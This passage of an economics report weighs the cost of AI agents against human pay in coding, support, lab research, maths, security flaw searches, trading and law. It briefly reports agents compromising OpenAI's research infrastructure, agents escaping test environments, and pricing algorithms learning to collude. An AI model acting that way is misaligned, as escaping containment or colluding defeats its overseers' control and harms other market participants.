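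Agents have since spread to other work. OpenAI's Codex began as a tool for software developers. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that its number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and grew fastest among non-developers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of non-developer users at organisations has grown 189-fold since August 2025, presumably from a very small start. Some of this use is still coding, since OpenAI's own non-technical staff regularly use Codex to automate chores, convert data and fix small technical problems.

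Johnston and colleagues also roughly compare legal work with research. In June 2026, the median OpenAI employee in a legal role produced 13 times as many tokens with Codex and ChatGPT as in November 2025, while the median researcher produced more than 50 times as many. Price and pay don't obviously explain the gap, because both groups do skilled work for the company that makes the models. The models may be worse at legal work, or lawyers may need longer to check the output. The lawyers may also have been heavier users to begin with, which would make their growth look slower.

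### Customer support

Customer support was among the first jobs that companies tried to automate on a large scale, even though support workers earn little and a wrong answer about a delivery date does little harm. This suggests that agents did not go first to the most valuable and riskiest work.

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the equivalent work of 700 full-time staff. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to profits that year, or about $1.45 per conversation if the volume held steady.

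Klarna partly reversed course in May 2025 because of the quality of its service, not the price of the agent. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person. Poor service is hard to spot in the figures because a customer who gives up can look the same as one whose problem the assistant has solved. Individual replies are easy to check, but it is harder to tell whether customers are gradually losing patience.

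Some vendors charge for each case their agent resolves, so their prices are unusually easy to compare with the cost of a worker. The software company Intercom introduced its agent, Fin, at 99 cents per resolved case. A worker who earns $25 an hour and resolves six cases an hour costs $4.17 per case, more than four times as much. An offshore worker who earns $6 an hour and works at the same speed costs $1 per case, so a firm would save almost nothing by using Fin instead. Vendors' prices include profit and other expenses, so the cost ratio itself is lower than these figures imply.

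The research firm Gartner has forecast that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved case, which is more than many offshore workers cost. This could happen even though the price of a given level of ability is falling fast, if vendors stop selling below cost or agents take on harder cases that need many more tokens. At $3, the agent would still be cheaper than the $25 worker but three times as expensive as the offshore one. Firms with offshore staff might then return some cases to people. That would confirm that wages matter when agents are expensive, but it wouldn't explain why support was automated so early.

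Engineers in these examples earn almost five times as much as support workers, yet agents came early to both jobs. In both, a person can check most of the output quickly, and most mistakes do limited damage. Models were also good at both code and conversation from the start. The early use of agents in support is therefore evidence against the "most valuable first" view, but it doesn't show which of the competing views is right.

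Ord's prediction applies when an agent costs more than a person. In most of these coding and support cases the agent cost less, so they don't test the prediction well. Evidence about how expensive agents are used has to come from people who spend far more on AI than an ordinary business does.

### AI research inside the laboratories

AI researchers are well paid and hard to find, and a better training method improves every product their employer sells. Their employers also control the chips that agents run on. If expensive agents are used for valuable work anywhere, they should be used for AI research. In Restrepo's model, scientific research is among the early uses of scarce compute, and Ord worried that developers would reserve their most expensive systems for themselves.

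OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company's median researcher used agents only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A November follow-up, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, put the median for October at $2,400. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes the same pace. OpenAI says that some of the growth came from researchers switching to more expensive models.

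A researcher may cost more or less than $2,400 a day, depending on their salary, shares and benefits. The next table assumes 250 working days a year.

| Yearly cost of a researcher | Cost per working day | Median AI use compared with pay | AI use at the 90th percentile compared with pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $1,200 | 2 times | 19 times |
| $600,000 | $2,400 | Equal | 10 times |
| $1,200,000 | $4,800 | Half | 5 times |

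If a researcher costs the company $600,000 a year, the median AI bill doubles that. At any of these levels of pay, the heaviest users' agents cost several times as much as the users themselves.

These figures compare the agents with the person directing them, not with the people who would otherwise do the agents' work, so they aren't cost ratios. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In September, when the figure was 3.1, the investor Tunguz (2026) pointed out in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* that one agent running around the clock would account for about three of those workdays. Running time also doesn't measure output, because an agent that spends all night on a dead end counts as much as one that finds a bug.

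Much of the spending may buy less work than METR's 3% figure suggests. At that ratio, $2,400 a day would buy the work of 33 researchers who each cost $600,000 a year. If every researcher at OpenAI had gained 33 colleagues, progress should have sped up enormously. The best outside measurement is of a different company, Anthropic, and shows a far smaller speedup. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined benchmarks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase.

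Several explanations could reconcile the two numbers. Agents may cost much more than 3% of a person's pay on research tasks, or produce a lot of work that nobody needs. OpenAI staff complained of "AI slop" and of agents' poor research judgment. Extra labour may also help little when experiments have to wait for chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that each added unit of inference becomes less valuable if inference grows much faster than human labour and some steps still need people. They list the split of laboratories' research budgets between people, experiments and inference among the field's biggest unknowns.

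OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so its cost could be well below $2,400. But if the company is short of chips, it loses sales when its researchers use them. The opportunity cost is then close to the list price, so $2,400 is the right figure to compare with pay.

### What the researchers think the agents are worth

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. The median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access. If a team of ten cost $2,400 per person per day, giving up four people would save $9,600 a day. The remaining six would use $14,400 of AI a day at the median rate, so the agents would cost more than the people given up to keep them. The two sums would be equal only if each researcher cost $3,600 a day, or $900,000 a year.

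The result suggests that some of this use might not survive if researchers had to pay for it from their own budgets, though answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, especially when it asks people to imagine losing their colleagues. The result also fits the prediction in an unexpected way. Laboratories may well be paying more for agents than for people, but partly because nobody makes their researchers stop when another dollar of inference is worth less than a dollar.

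Unlike other businesses, AI laboratories can use better agents to build the next generation of agents, which gives them a reason to overpay. According to Cunningham and colleagues, progress would keep accelerating without more people or compute only if each one-unit gain on an index of model capability raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each gain has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, and this figure has been rising. By this estimate, today's agents add some value to future ones, but not enough to justify unlimited spending.

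### Which research tasks agents do

OpenAI's researchers at first used agents mostly to write code, and later also used them for technical help and monitoring training runs. In October, agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that better models may not explain the whole increase, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.

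The rates vary far more by type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running and serving models. A higher success rate leaves more time for checking before delegation stops being worthwhile. If inference costs 3% of a person's pay, the rule of thumb from McKinsey's Lari Hämäläinen implies that monitoring is worth delegating as long as checking takes less than 76% of the time a person would need for the task. The limit for model-serving code is 22%. It drops to 5% if inference costs 20% of a person's pay, and many of those coding tasks would no longer be worth delegating.

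These limits are somewhat too strict because they count a task as worthless if a person has to step in. Researchers often step in and still save time. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

People kept the most consequential decisions. High-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of what agents wrote, and researchers still chose which ideas to pursue and whether to scale up or stop a system. A bad choice can waste months of work on thousands of chips. When staff sampled ideas from the development of GPT-6 Astra, they credited them to people, although they said Codex had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. The laboratories' practice therefore supports half of the prediction. They use large amounts of expensive inference in a very valuable field, but they give agents tasks that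 people can define and check, and leave the biggest decisions to people. Agents on modest tasks can still cause trouble, and in July some of them compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure.

The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises, so the work is not fully autonomous. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

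### Mathematics

Ord's original example of a task worth a thousand times the usual inference was a hard maths problem, and AI developers now use their models on many such problems. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions that a computer can check. The next day, it revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It made more corrections later in the month.

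Mathematics is valuable to a developer, if only because it shows what a model can do, but the stakes are low, since a false proof withdrawn within a day harms hardly anyone. Formal proofs are also unusually easy to check, though a specialist may need weeks to read a long informal one. Developers' enthusiasm for mathematics therefore fits both Ord's view and that of Catalini and colleagues.

It also shows a limit of comparing agents' costs with wages. An agent that solves a problem mathematicians have failed to solve for decades has no obvious cost ratio, because paying people had never produced a solution. The same applies to some ordinary business tasks. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* argues that better models let a firm fix a process that once took too much specialist time, or enter a market that it couldn't previously serve at a profit. In such cases the agent replaces nobody, so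 where an expensive agent is used depends on the margin, just as it does when every qualified person is busy.

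## Finding security flaws

Old security flaws in well-studied software resemble those unsolved maths problems, because people had searched for years without finding them. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos, a model it was offering only to selected companies, had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. Of the three usual examples of valuable and risky work, security had the best theoretical case for early automation. A developer has also published what its searches for flaws cost.

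### The price of a search

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, asked Mythos to find a security flaw, and let it read the code and run the program. They gave each agent a different file to avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times. Mythos had first rated the files from 1 to 5 for how likely they were to contain interesting flaws, and the agents started with the highest-rated files. A final agent read each report and discarded the trivial ones.

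A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight". Nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the cost of finding the flaw should include the other runs.

The average run cost at most $20. If one run in a thousand finds a flaw like this, finding one would cost about $20,000 on average, and could easily cost more. At those odds, a second search of a thousand runs would find nothing comparable 37% of the time.

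Counting the other findings lowers the cost per finding. If "several dozen" means 40, each finding cost about $500. A firm that wants to clean up its software can reasonably use that figure, but one that cares only about the worst flaws should use the full $20,000. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws, one of them 16 years old.

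Some searches find very little. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recalls that Mythos reported five findings in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real security flaw.

### What people charge

Many software projects used to pay outsiders a reward, called a bug bounty, for each real flaw they reported. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, gives its rates in *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024). A minor flaw earned about $500, a serious one almost $5,000, and the average was $1,220. Only 73 of the 477 reports proved to be security flaws. Researchers have to cover the cost of failed searches themselves, so a bounty should be compared with Mythos's cost per finding over the whole search, not with the $50.

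A firm can also hire people to look for flaws. According to the FreeBSD Project's *Security Audits* (2025), an audit of two parts of the FreeBSD operating system had a budget of $137,500. The FreeBSD Foundation (2024) counted 27 issues, seven of which attackers couldn't have exploited. The budget also covered repairs and a review of how FreeBSD's developers work, so dividing it by 27 overstates the cost of finding each issue. Synacktiv (2024), the firm that did the audit, spent 60 person-days on the code. At $120 an hour, that would cost $57,600, though a specialist firm probably charges more.

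| Search | Cost | Found | Cost per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos on OpenBSD | Under $20,000 | Several dozen | About $500, if 40 |
| curl's bounties | $84,260 | 69 flaws | $1,220 |
| FreeBSD audit, labour only | About $57,600 | 27 issues | About $2,100 |
| FreeBSD audit, whole budget | $137,500 | 27 issues | About $5,100 |

Mythos looks cheaper than people here, but the comparison is rough. The findings differ in seriousness, and the $20,000 excludes pay for the people who set up the search and checked the results. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* estimates that a flaw worth acting on costs a few thousand dollars to find, which is close to what people charge.

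Total bills can still be very large. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that one analyst at the security company used $41,700 of tokens in a month-long test of Mythos, a rate of about $500,000 a year. Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* puts the full cost of a security engineer at $150,000 a year, or $12,500 a month. To be worth their price, the analyst's agents would have had to do the work of more than three engineers.

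Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports a claim by Palo Alto Networks, a security company, that the best models did a year's worth of penetration testing (trying to break into a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses) in under three weeks. Tenable, another security company, nevertheless concluded that running Mythos continuously would cost too much and that firms should save it for high-value targets. Ord predicted this kind of rationing, although Tenable's reason was partly the cost of checking what the model found.

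### Why expensive searches can pay

If a flaw in a bank's payment system has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million theft, finding and fixing it is worth $100,000, five times the cost of the whole OpenBSD search. That value is a reason to use an agent instead of people if people have overlooked the flaw for decades, as they had in OpenBSD.

The runs don't depend on one another, so a firm can do them all at once. A person who needed a day for each file would take four working years to get through a thousand. The firm can also pay for a few runs at a time and stop when they no longer find much. A failed run costs only about $20 if the agent stays inside its test environment, but some agents in 2026 got out of theirs.

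A cheap test can often confirm a security flaw. Carlini and colleagues looked mostly for errors in how programs use memory, which a standard tool can detect while the program runs. When they used an earlier model to search the Firefox browser, they sent its developers 112 such bugs, all of which were real. They said they concentrated on memory errors partly because these are easy to check, so the cost of checking mattered even in this valuable field.

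### Cheaper models and known flaws

Buyers wouldn't need Mythos if older models could do the same work. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* tested the publicly available GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on flaws that Anthropic had already disclosed. Both models found the flaws in FreeBSD and in Botan, a cryptography library, in all three attempts. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Neither fully identified the flaws in FFmpeg or wolfSSL, another cryptography library. Scanning a file always cost less than $30.

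Vidoc Security knew which files to scan. Its cost of just under $30 per file is comparable to Anthropic's $50, because both figures leave out the cost of searching all the other files. At Vidoc's rate, scanning a thousand files would cost nearly $30,000, more than Anthropic spent on OpenBSD. Every file in the test also had a flaw, so the test couldn't measure how often the models raise false alarms about files without one.

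The security company AISLE made the task easier still by showing models the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw. All eight models spotted it, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code can evidently be very cheap, and most of the $20,000 was spent on searching places where there was nothing to find.

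The replication is better evidence about ability. It shows that models available before Mythos could recognise some of the best-known flaws Mythos found, and that two similarly priced models can get completely different results on the same flaw. Vidoc Security thinks the hard part is validating and prioritising the findings. It sells tools for this, but Anthropic, which sells the models, reached much the same conclusion.

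### More findings than people can check

Contrast Security had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model than Mythos, scan a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. Checking them all, at half an hour each and $72 an hour, would cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan.

A more thorough scan would have produced fewer false alarms. Contrast Security estimated that it would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in inference, or $65,000 to $150,000 including checking, which is about the same total as for the cheap scan. This suggests that expensive agents can also be worth paying for because they save reviewers' time. If reviewers cost twice as much, the cheap scan would cost $256,000 in total and the thorough one $87,000 to $193,000.

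The $128,000 figure is probably too high, because a firm could skip the least plausible findings and Contrast Security has its own security product to sell. But in Contrast's tests, AI didn't remove the need for human checking. When models from three developers voted on 523 findings, they confirmed 15% and left 57% for further analysis. Engineers then found that half of the findings that got through the vote were false alarms. Catalini and colleagues recommend using checkers from different developers, which helped here but wasn't enough.

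Anthropic has the same problem on a larger scale. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that outside security firms had reviewed only 1,900 of the 23,019 possible flaws Mythos had found in open-source software. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the rest. Those counts dated from May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them on its public dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
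|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The November figures include findings from other Claude models, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, the outside firms reviewed about 27 findings a day between the two dates. At that pace, they would need more than three years for the remaining 31,590, even if the agents found nothing new.

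The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they had reviewed by November, but the rate for the rest could be lower. The software company Echo warned that the May sample was probably not random, Help Net Security reports. If Anthropic sends out its most serious or most convincing findings first, the remaining ones will be of lower quality.

Confirming that a flaw exists also doesn't establish how severe it is. Carlini and colleagues found that their contractors gave 89% of 198 flaws exactly the same severity rating as Mythos did. But Garrity found that maintainers gave lower ratings than Claude. Of the findings both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. One likely reason is that maintainers know how people use the software, and exploiting a flaw that looks disastrous in the code may require access that no outsider has. A firm that worked through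 its findings in the model's order would spend some of its scarcest hours on less important flaws.

### The people who have to fix them

Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and they receive reports whether or not they asked anyone to look for flaws. In May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), some of them asked the company to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 Anthropic had reported. By November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 findings without an outside review, some at the maintainers' request. Skipping that review shortens Anthropic's queue but leaves the checking to the maintainers.

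Delay also wastes some of the search effort. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had already fixed by the time Anthropic reported them. Running many searches in parallel also produces duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the November count of reported flaws was lower than October's partly because many reports were duplicates.

curl stopped paying bounties in February 2026, after a flood of worthless AI-written reports. The reports have since become much better, but Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes them as "easy to generate" and "hard to process". Each takes hours or days to assess, and the good ones take longest. Bounties made sense when searching was the expensive part. Once anyone could search for a few dollars, a reward for finding flaws mainly bought curl more reports to read.

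A single maintainer can get through a surprising number of reports if they are good enough. In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), the programmer pancake describes receiving 372 reports from Anthropic about radare2, a software analysis program that pancake maintains largely alone. Each report included a way to reproduce the flaw, and pancake found no false alarms. With help from AI and time off from other duties at work, pancake fixed about 200 of the flaws in four days. Anthropic's suggested patches often needed rework because they treated a symptom or ignored how the program was meant to work. A search for similar flaws then raised the total to about 1,500 findings, including duplicates.

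Companies that search their own code can move faster. Anthropic reported that business customers used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and said they were this fast largely because they didn't have to go through volunteers. GitHub and Microsoft tried doing more of the checking before they contacted anyone, and reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

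### What set the pace

The models' growing ability best explains when AI searches for security flaws took off, because two large increases in the number of flaws found did not require lower prices. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 flaws while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. Mythos also found 372 flaws in radare2 after its developer, pancake, had fixed everything an OpenAI security tool found.

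The "most valuable first" view explains why people searched operating systems and browsers before less important software. But the view is about which tasks agents do first when they cost more than people, and these agents seem to have cost about the same or less per finding. AI developers also paid for much of the searching themselves, and they had reasons an ordinary buyer lacks, such as demonstrating a new model. The OpenBSD search is therefore weak evidence of what firms will pay for.

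The cost of checking findings now has the most influence on how much good the agents do. It didn't stop Anthropic from searching, because keeping an unchecked finding costs the searcher almost nothing. But another $20 run is worth very little if nobody will read the result for three years. A firm that has to check and repair its own code should stop buying searches well before its backlog gets that long and spend the money on reviewers.

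In June 2026, FreeBSD began a six-month search for flaws using AI, with a grant that FOSS Force's *FreeBSD Launches AI-Assisted Project to Find and Fix Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts at $250,000. Kamdem, who announced the project on FreeBSD's forum, said the money would hire members of FreeBSD's security team to find and patch flaws, and that they would write every patch by hand. The project gets its AI models and tokens free.

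## Trading and legal work

Trading and law, along with computer security, are the standard examples of valuable and risky work. An agent can often prove that a security flaw is real by crashing the program, but trading and law offer no proof that quick. They also differ in how soon mistakes show up. A wrong order can lose money within a second, while a badly drafted clause can sit in a contract for years. If high margins and high stakes attract autonomous agents, both fields should have many of them by now, but if ease of checking matters more, trading should be well ahead of law.

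### Programs that trade on their own

Trading is ahead in automation, mainly because of software much older than language models. For decades, banks and funds have used programs that follow fixed rules, such as buying a share on one exchange and selling it on another whenever the prices differ by more than the fees. Nobody approves each order, because the price difference would be gone before a person could react. These programs show that firms will let software act alone when the stakes are very high, but because they cost almost nothing per decision, they don't show who buys agents that cost more than people.

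The best-known failure of such a program happened at Knight Capital, a large US broker, on August 1, 2012. Knight's router, which sent customers' orders to the exchanges, lost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, traced the loss to a software update. Staff had installed new code on the router, but one of its eight servers still held an old, unused function, and the update switched it back on. Because of a change Knight had made in 2005, that function kept sending orders after customers had received all their shares.

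The router had 212 small customer orders to fill but sent out millions of orders, which led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

The SEC also found that an internal system at Knight had sent staff 97 automated emails identifying an error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day. Fast feedback helps little unless a person or a program is ready to respond to it.

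Having a person approve every order would have been impractical, because four million orders at ten seconds each would take one person more than five working years. US law relies on automatic limits instead. The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million* explains that the rule is meant to stop brokers from endangering their own finances, other traders and the market. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the checks must cover mistaken orders, duplicate orders and orders that would exceed the firm's preset credit or capital limits.

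Knight had a tool that monitored its risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that the tool wasn't linked to the system that sent orders, so it couldn't stop them when the firm passed its limits. Finance Magnates reports that Knight also lacked a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Since 212 orders went in and millions came out, even a crude comparison would have caught the fault almost at once. Knight lost about 7% of the value of the positions it built up. At that rate, it would have lost $7 million if a limit had stopped the router at $100 million.

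A broker has to apply these limits whether an order comes from a fixed rule or a language model. They make it much safer to let an agent trade unattended, and they cost very little per order. But they are designed to catch malfunctions and can miss bad judgment. An agent could lose 1% of its money every trading day, which adds up to 92% over a year of 250 trading days, without ever sending an order large enough to trip a limit.

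Knight bore the loss from its own mistake. According to Finextra, a group of investors saved it from bankruptcy, and it later merged with Getco, another trading firm. The SEC fined it $12 million, less than 3% of the trading loss. A firm that trades with its own money therefore has a strong reason to control its software even without a regulator.

### What funds let language models do

Funds have been much slower to let language models place orders. In July 2025, the investment manager Man Group told Bloomberg about AlphaGPT, a system that proposes trading signals, writes the code for them and tests them on past data. An investment committee still decides which signals the firm trades on. The hedge fund Bridgewater went further in 2024, when it launched a fund of about $2 billion that relies mainly on machine learning for its decisions. But Bridgewater combines its own models with language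 models from other companies, so nobody can credit the fund's returns to language models alone. Banks mostly use language models for work outside trading. By 2025, JPMorgan Chase had given about 200,000 employees a tool called LLM Suite, largely for work such as drafting and summarising documents.

One reason for caution is that funds can't test a language model the usual way, by running it on past prices. Current models have already learned how markets moved in March 2020, for example, so asking one what it would have traded then proves little (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Researchers call this lookahead bias. A fund can avoid it by testing only on data from after the model's training, but new models arrive so often that each has only a short history to test on. The alternative is to let the model trade in a live market.

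The best-known live trial is Alpha Arena, which the AI lab Nof1 ran for just over two weeks in late 2025. Six models received the same prompts and $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances.

| Model | Final balance | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
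| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the six models lost about 30% of their money. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* puts the loss of OpenAI's model at 63%. All six are now far behind the best models. In July 2026, HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reported a trial in live foreign exchange markets, where a Qwen model again made the largest profit. The second win might reflect skill or luck. If six equally good traders competed twice, the same one would win both contests one time in six.

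A fortnight is far too short to tell skill from luck. Suppose an agent's strategy beats a safe investment by an average of μ (mu) a year, and its yearly returns have a standard deviation of σ (sigma), a measure of how much they vary. The number of years before its average return is two standard errors above that of the safe investment, a common threshold for ruling out luck, is about

T = (2σ/μ)²

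If an agent earns an extra 10% a year on average and its yearly returns vary by 20%, it takes 16 years to show that the gains aren't luck. If the agent makes thousands of small, unrelated trades and its yearly returns vary by only 5%, it takes one year. Testing a language model that makes a few large bets therefore takes much longer than testing a rule-based program that makes tiny profits on a huge number of trades, even though the result of each bet is known within days.

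In trading, faulty orders show up very quickly, but weak strategies take a very long time to show. Automatic limits deal well with faulty orders, which is why firms could automate order placement so early. At Man Group, the investment committee deals with weak strategies.

### When trading programs learn to collude

Limits on individual orders also can't catch harm that arises from several programs acting together. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by the economists Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, simulated two companies that set prices with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each algorithm chose from 15 prices, could see what both companies had charged in the previous round, and learned by trial and error which choices brought the most profit. The algorithms couldn't communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

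Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by how far profits rose above the competitive level:

Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit after the algorithms have finished learning, π_N is the profit under ordinary competition, and π_M is the profit if the companies acted as a single monopoly. Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under full collusion. Across a wide range of settings, each run 1,000 times, the average Δ was between 0.7 and 0.9. It was 0.85 in the main example and still 0.56 with four companies instead of two. The threat of a price war kept prices up. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

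Dou, Goldstein and Ji found a similar result for financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Their simulated speculators learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would and earned higher profits at other traders' expense. Both studies used simple algorithms that needed very many rounds to learn, in markets that stayed stable. Real markets change much faster, so these simulations show that collusion is possible, but not how common it is.

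Knight had a strong incentive to prevent its own loss, but a firm whose algorithm learns to collude makes more money at the expense of other traders, who may never find out. Each order looks normal, so the market access rule wouldn't stop the collusion. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to leave agents unchecked in this situation, and here the stakes for the firm itself may be close to zero.

### What lawyers and legal AI cost

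Lawyers at top firms charge enough to justify the cost of almost any agent. When the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell applied in 2022 to work on the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, it quoted $1,575 to $2,165 an hour for partners and special counsel, and $810 to $1,475 for associates.

AI tools for lawyers cost much less. In 2025, Thomson Reuters listed its legal assistant CoCounsel at $225 per user a month, about what the cheapest of those associates would charge for 17 minutes. At that price, the tool is worth buying if it saves an associate even half an hour a month. The price of AI therefore can't be the reason lawyers are still in charge, and legal work so far isn't a case of agents costing more than people.

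Some legal work runs without a lawyer reading every item. In large lawsuits, each side may have to search millions of documents for evidence, and US courts have allowed software to do much of the sorting since a New York judge approved the practice in 2012. Lawyers train the software on examples and check samples of its decisions, but they never read most of the documents it rejects. This works because a sample gives a good estimate of the error rate, and missing one of several similar emails rarely decides a case.

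The English firm Garfield AI automates whole cases for businesses recovering small debts, up to £10,000. When it opened in May 2025, it charged £2 for a polite reminder letter. England's regulator of solicitors approved it on the condition that the system would not propose case law, where invented material is a known risk. The client must approve each step, and named solicitors remain responsible for the work. One of the founders planned to check every document at first and only a sample later.

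Garfield's £2 letters are at the opposite end of the legal market from bankruptcy work billed at $2,000 an hour. Most people owed a few hundred pounds would never hire a lawyer, so Garfield often has no competition. Its letters are also short and nearly identical, which makes them easy to check.

### Invented citations

Court filings provide the best evidence of what happens when nobody checks legal work. Language models sometimes cite cases that don't exist, or attribute statements to real cases that never contained them. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) lists decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database had around 90 entries in April 2025 and 1,333 a year later (Mukunda, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*), and 2,334 by November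 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

The numbers may be falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the first eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, mainly credits better AI models and tools. But some of the decline probably comes from delays in finding cases. The database grew by 150 entries between October 10 and November 23, but it held only 117 cases from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries were older cases. More late entries are likely, but the fourth quarter was on course for only about 200 cases, and it would take many of them to close that gap.

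Nobody knows what share of AI-assisted filings contains invented material, because the database includes only cases that a court noticed. Charlotin concludes that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Matthew Lee, 2026) listed just 100 suspected or confirmed cases in the United Kingdom by late October.

Most of the US cases involved people representing themselves. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in October 2026, of which 885 were in this group and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Where courts recorded the lawyer's tool, it was most often ChatGPT, but in 30 to 40 cases it was a product made for lawyers.

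Those products search a library of real cases before they answer, which reduces fabrication but doesn't prevent it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that put the products' error rates at 17% to 33%. If each answer has a 17% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a lawyer who asks twenty questions has a 98% chance of getting at least one false answer. Newer tools are probably much better, but even at a 1% error rate, that chance would be 18%.

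### The lawyer who signs is responsible

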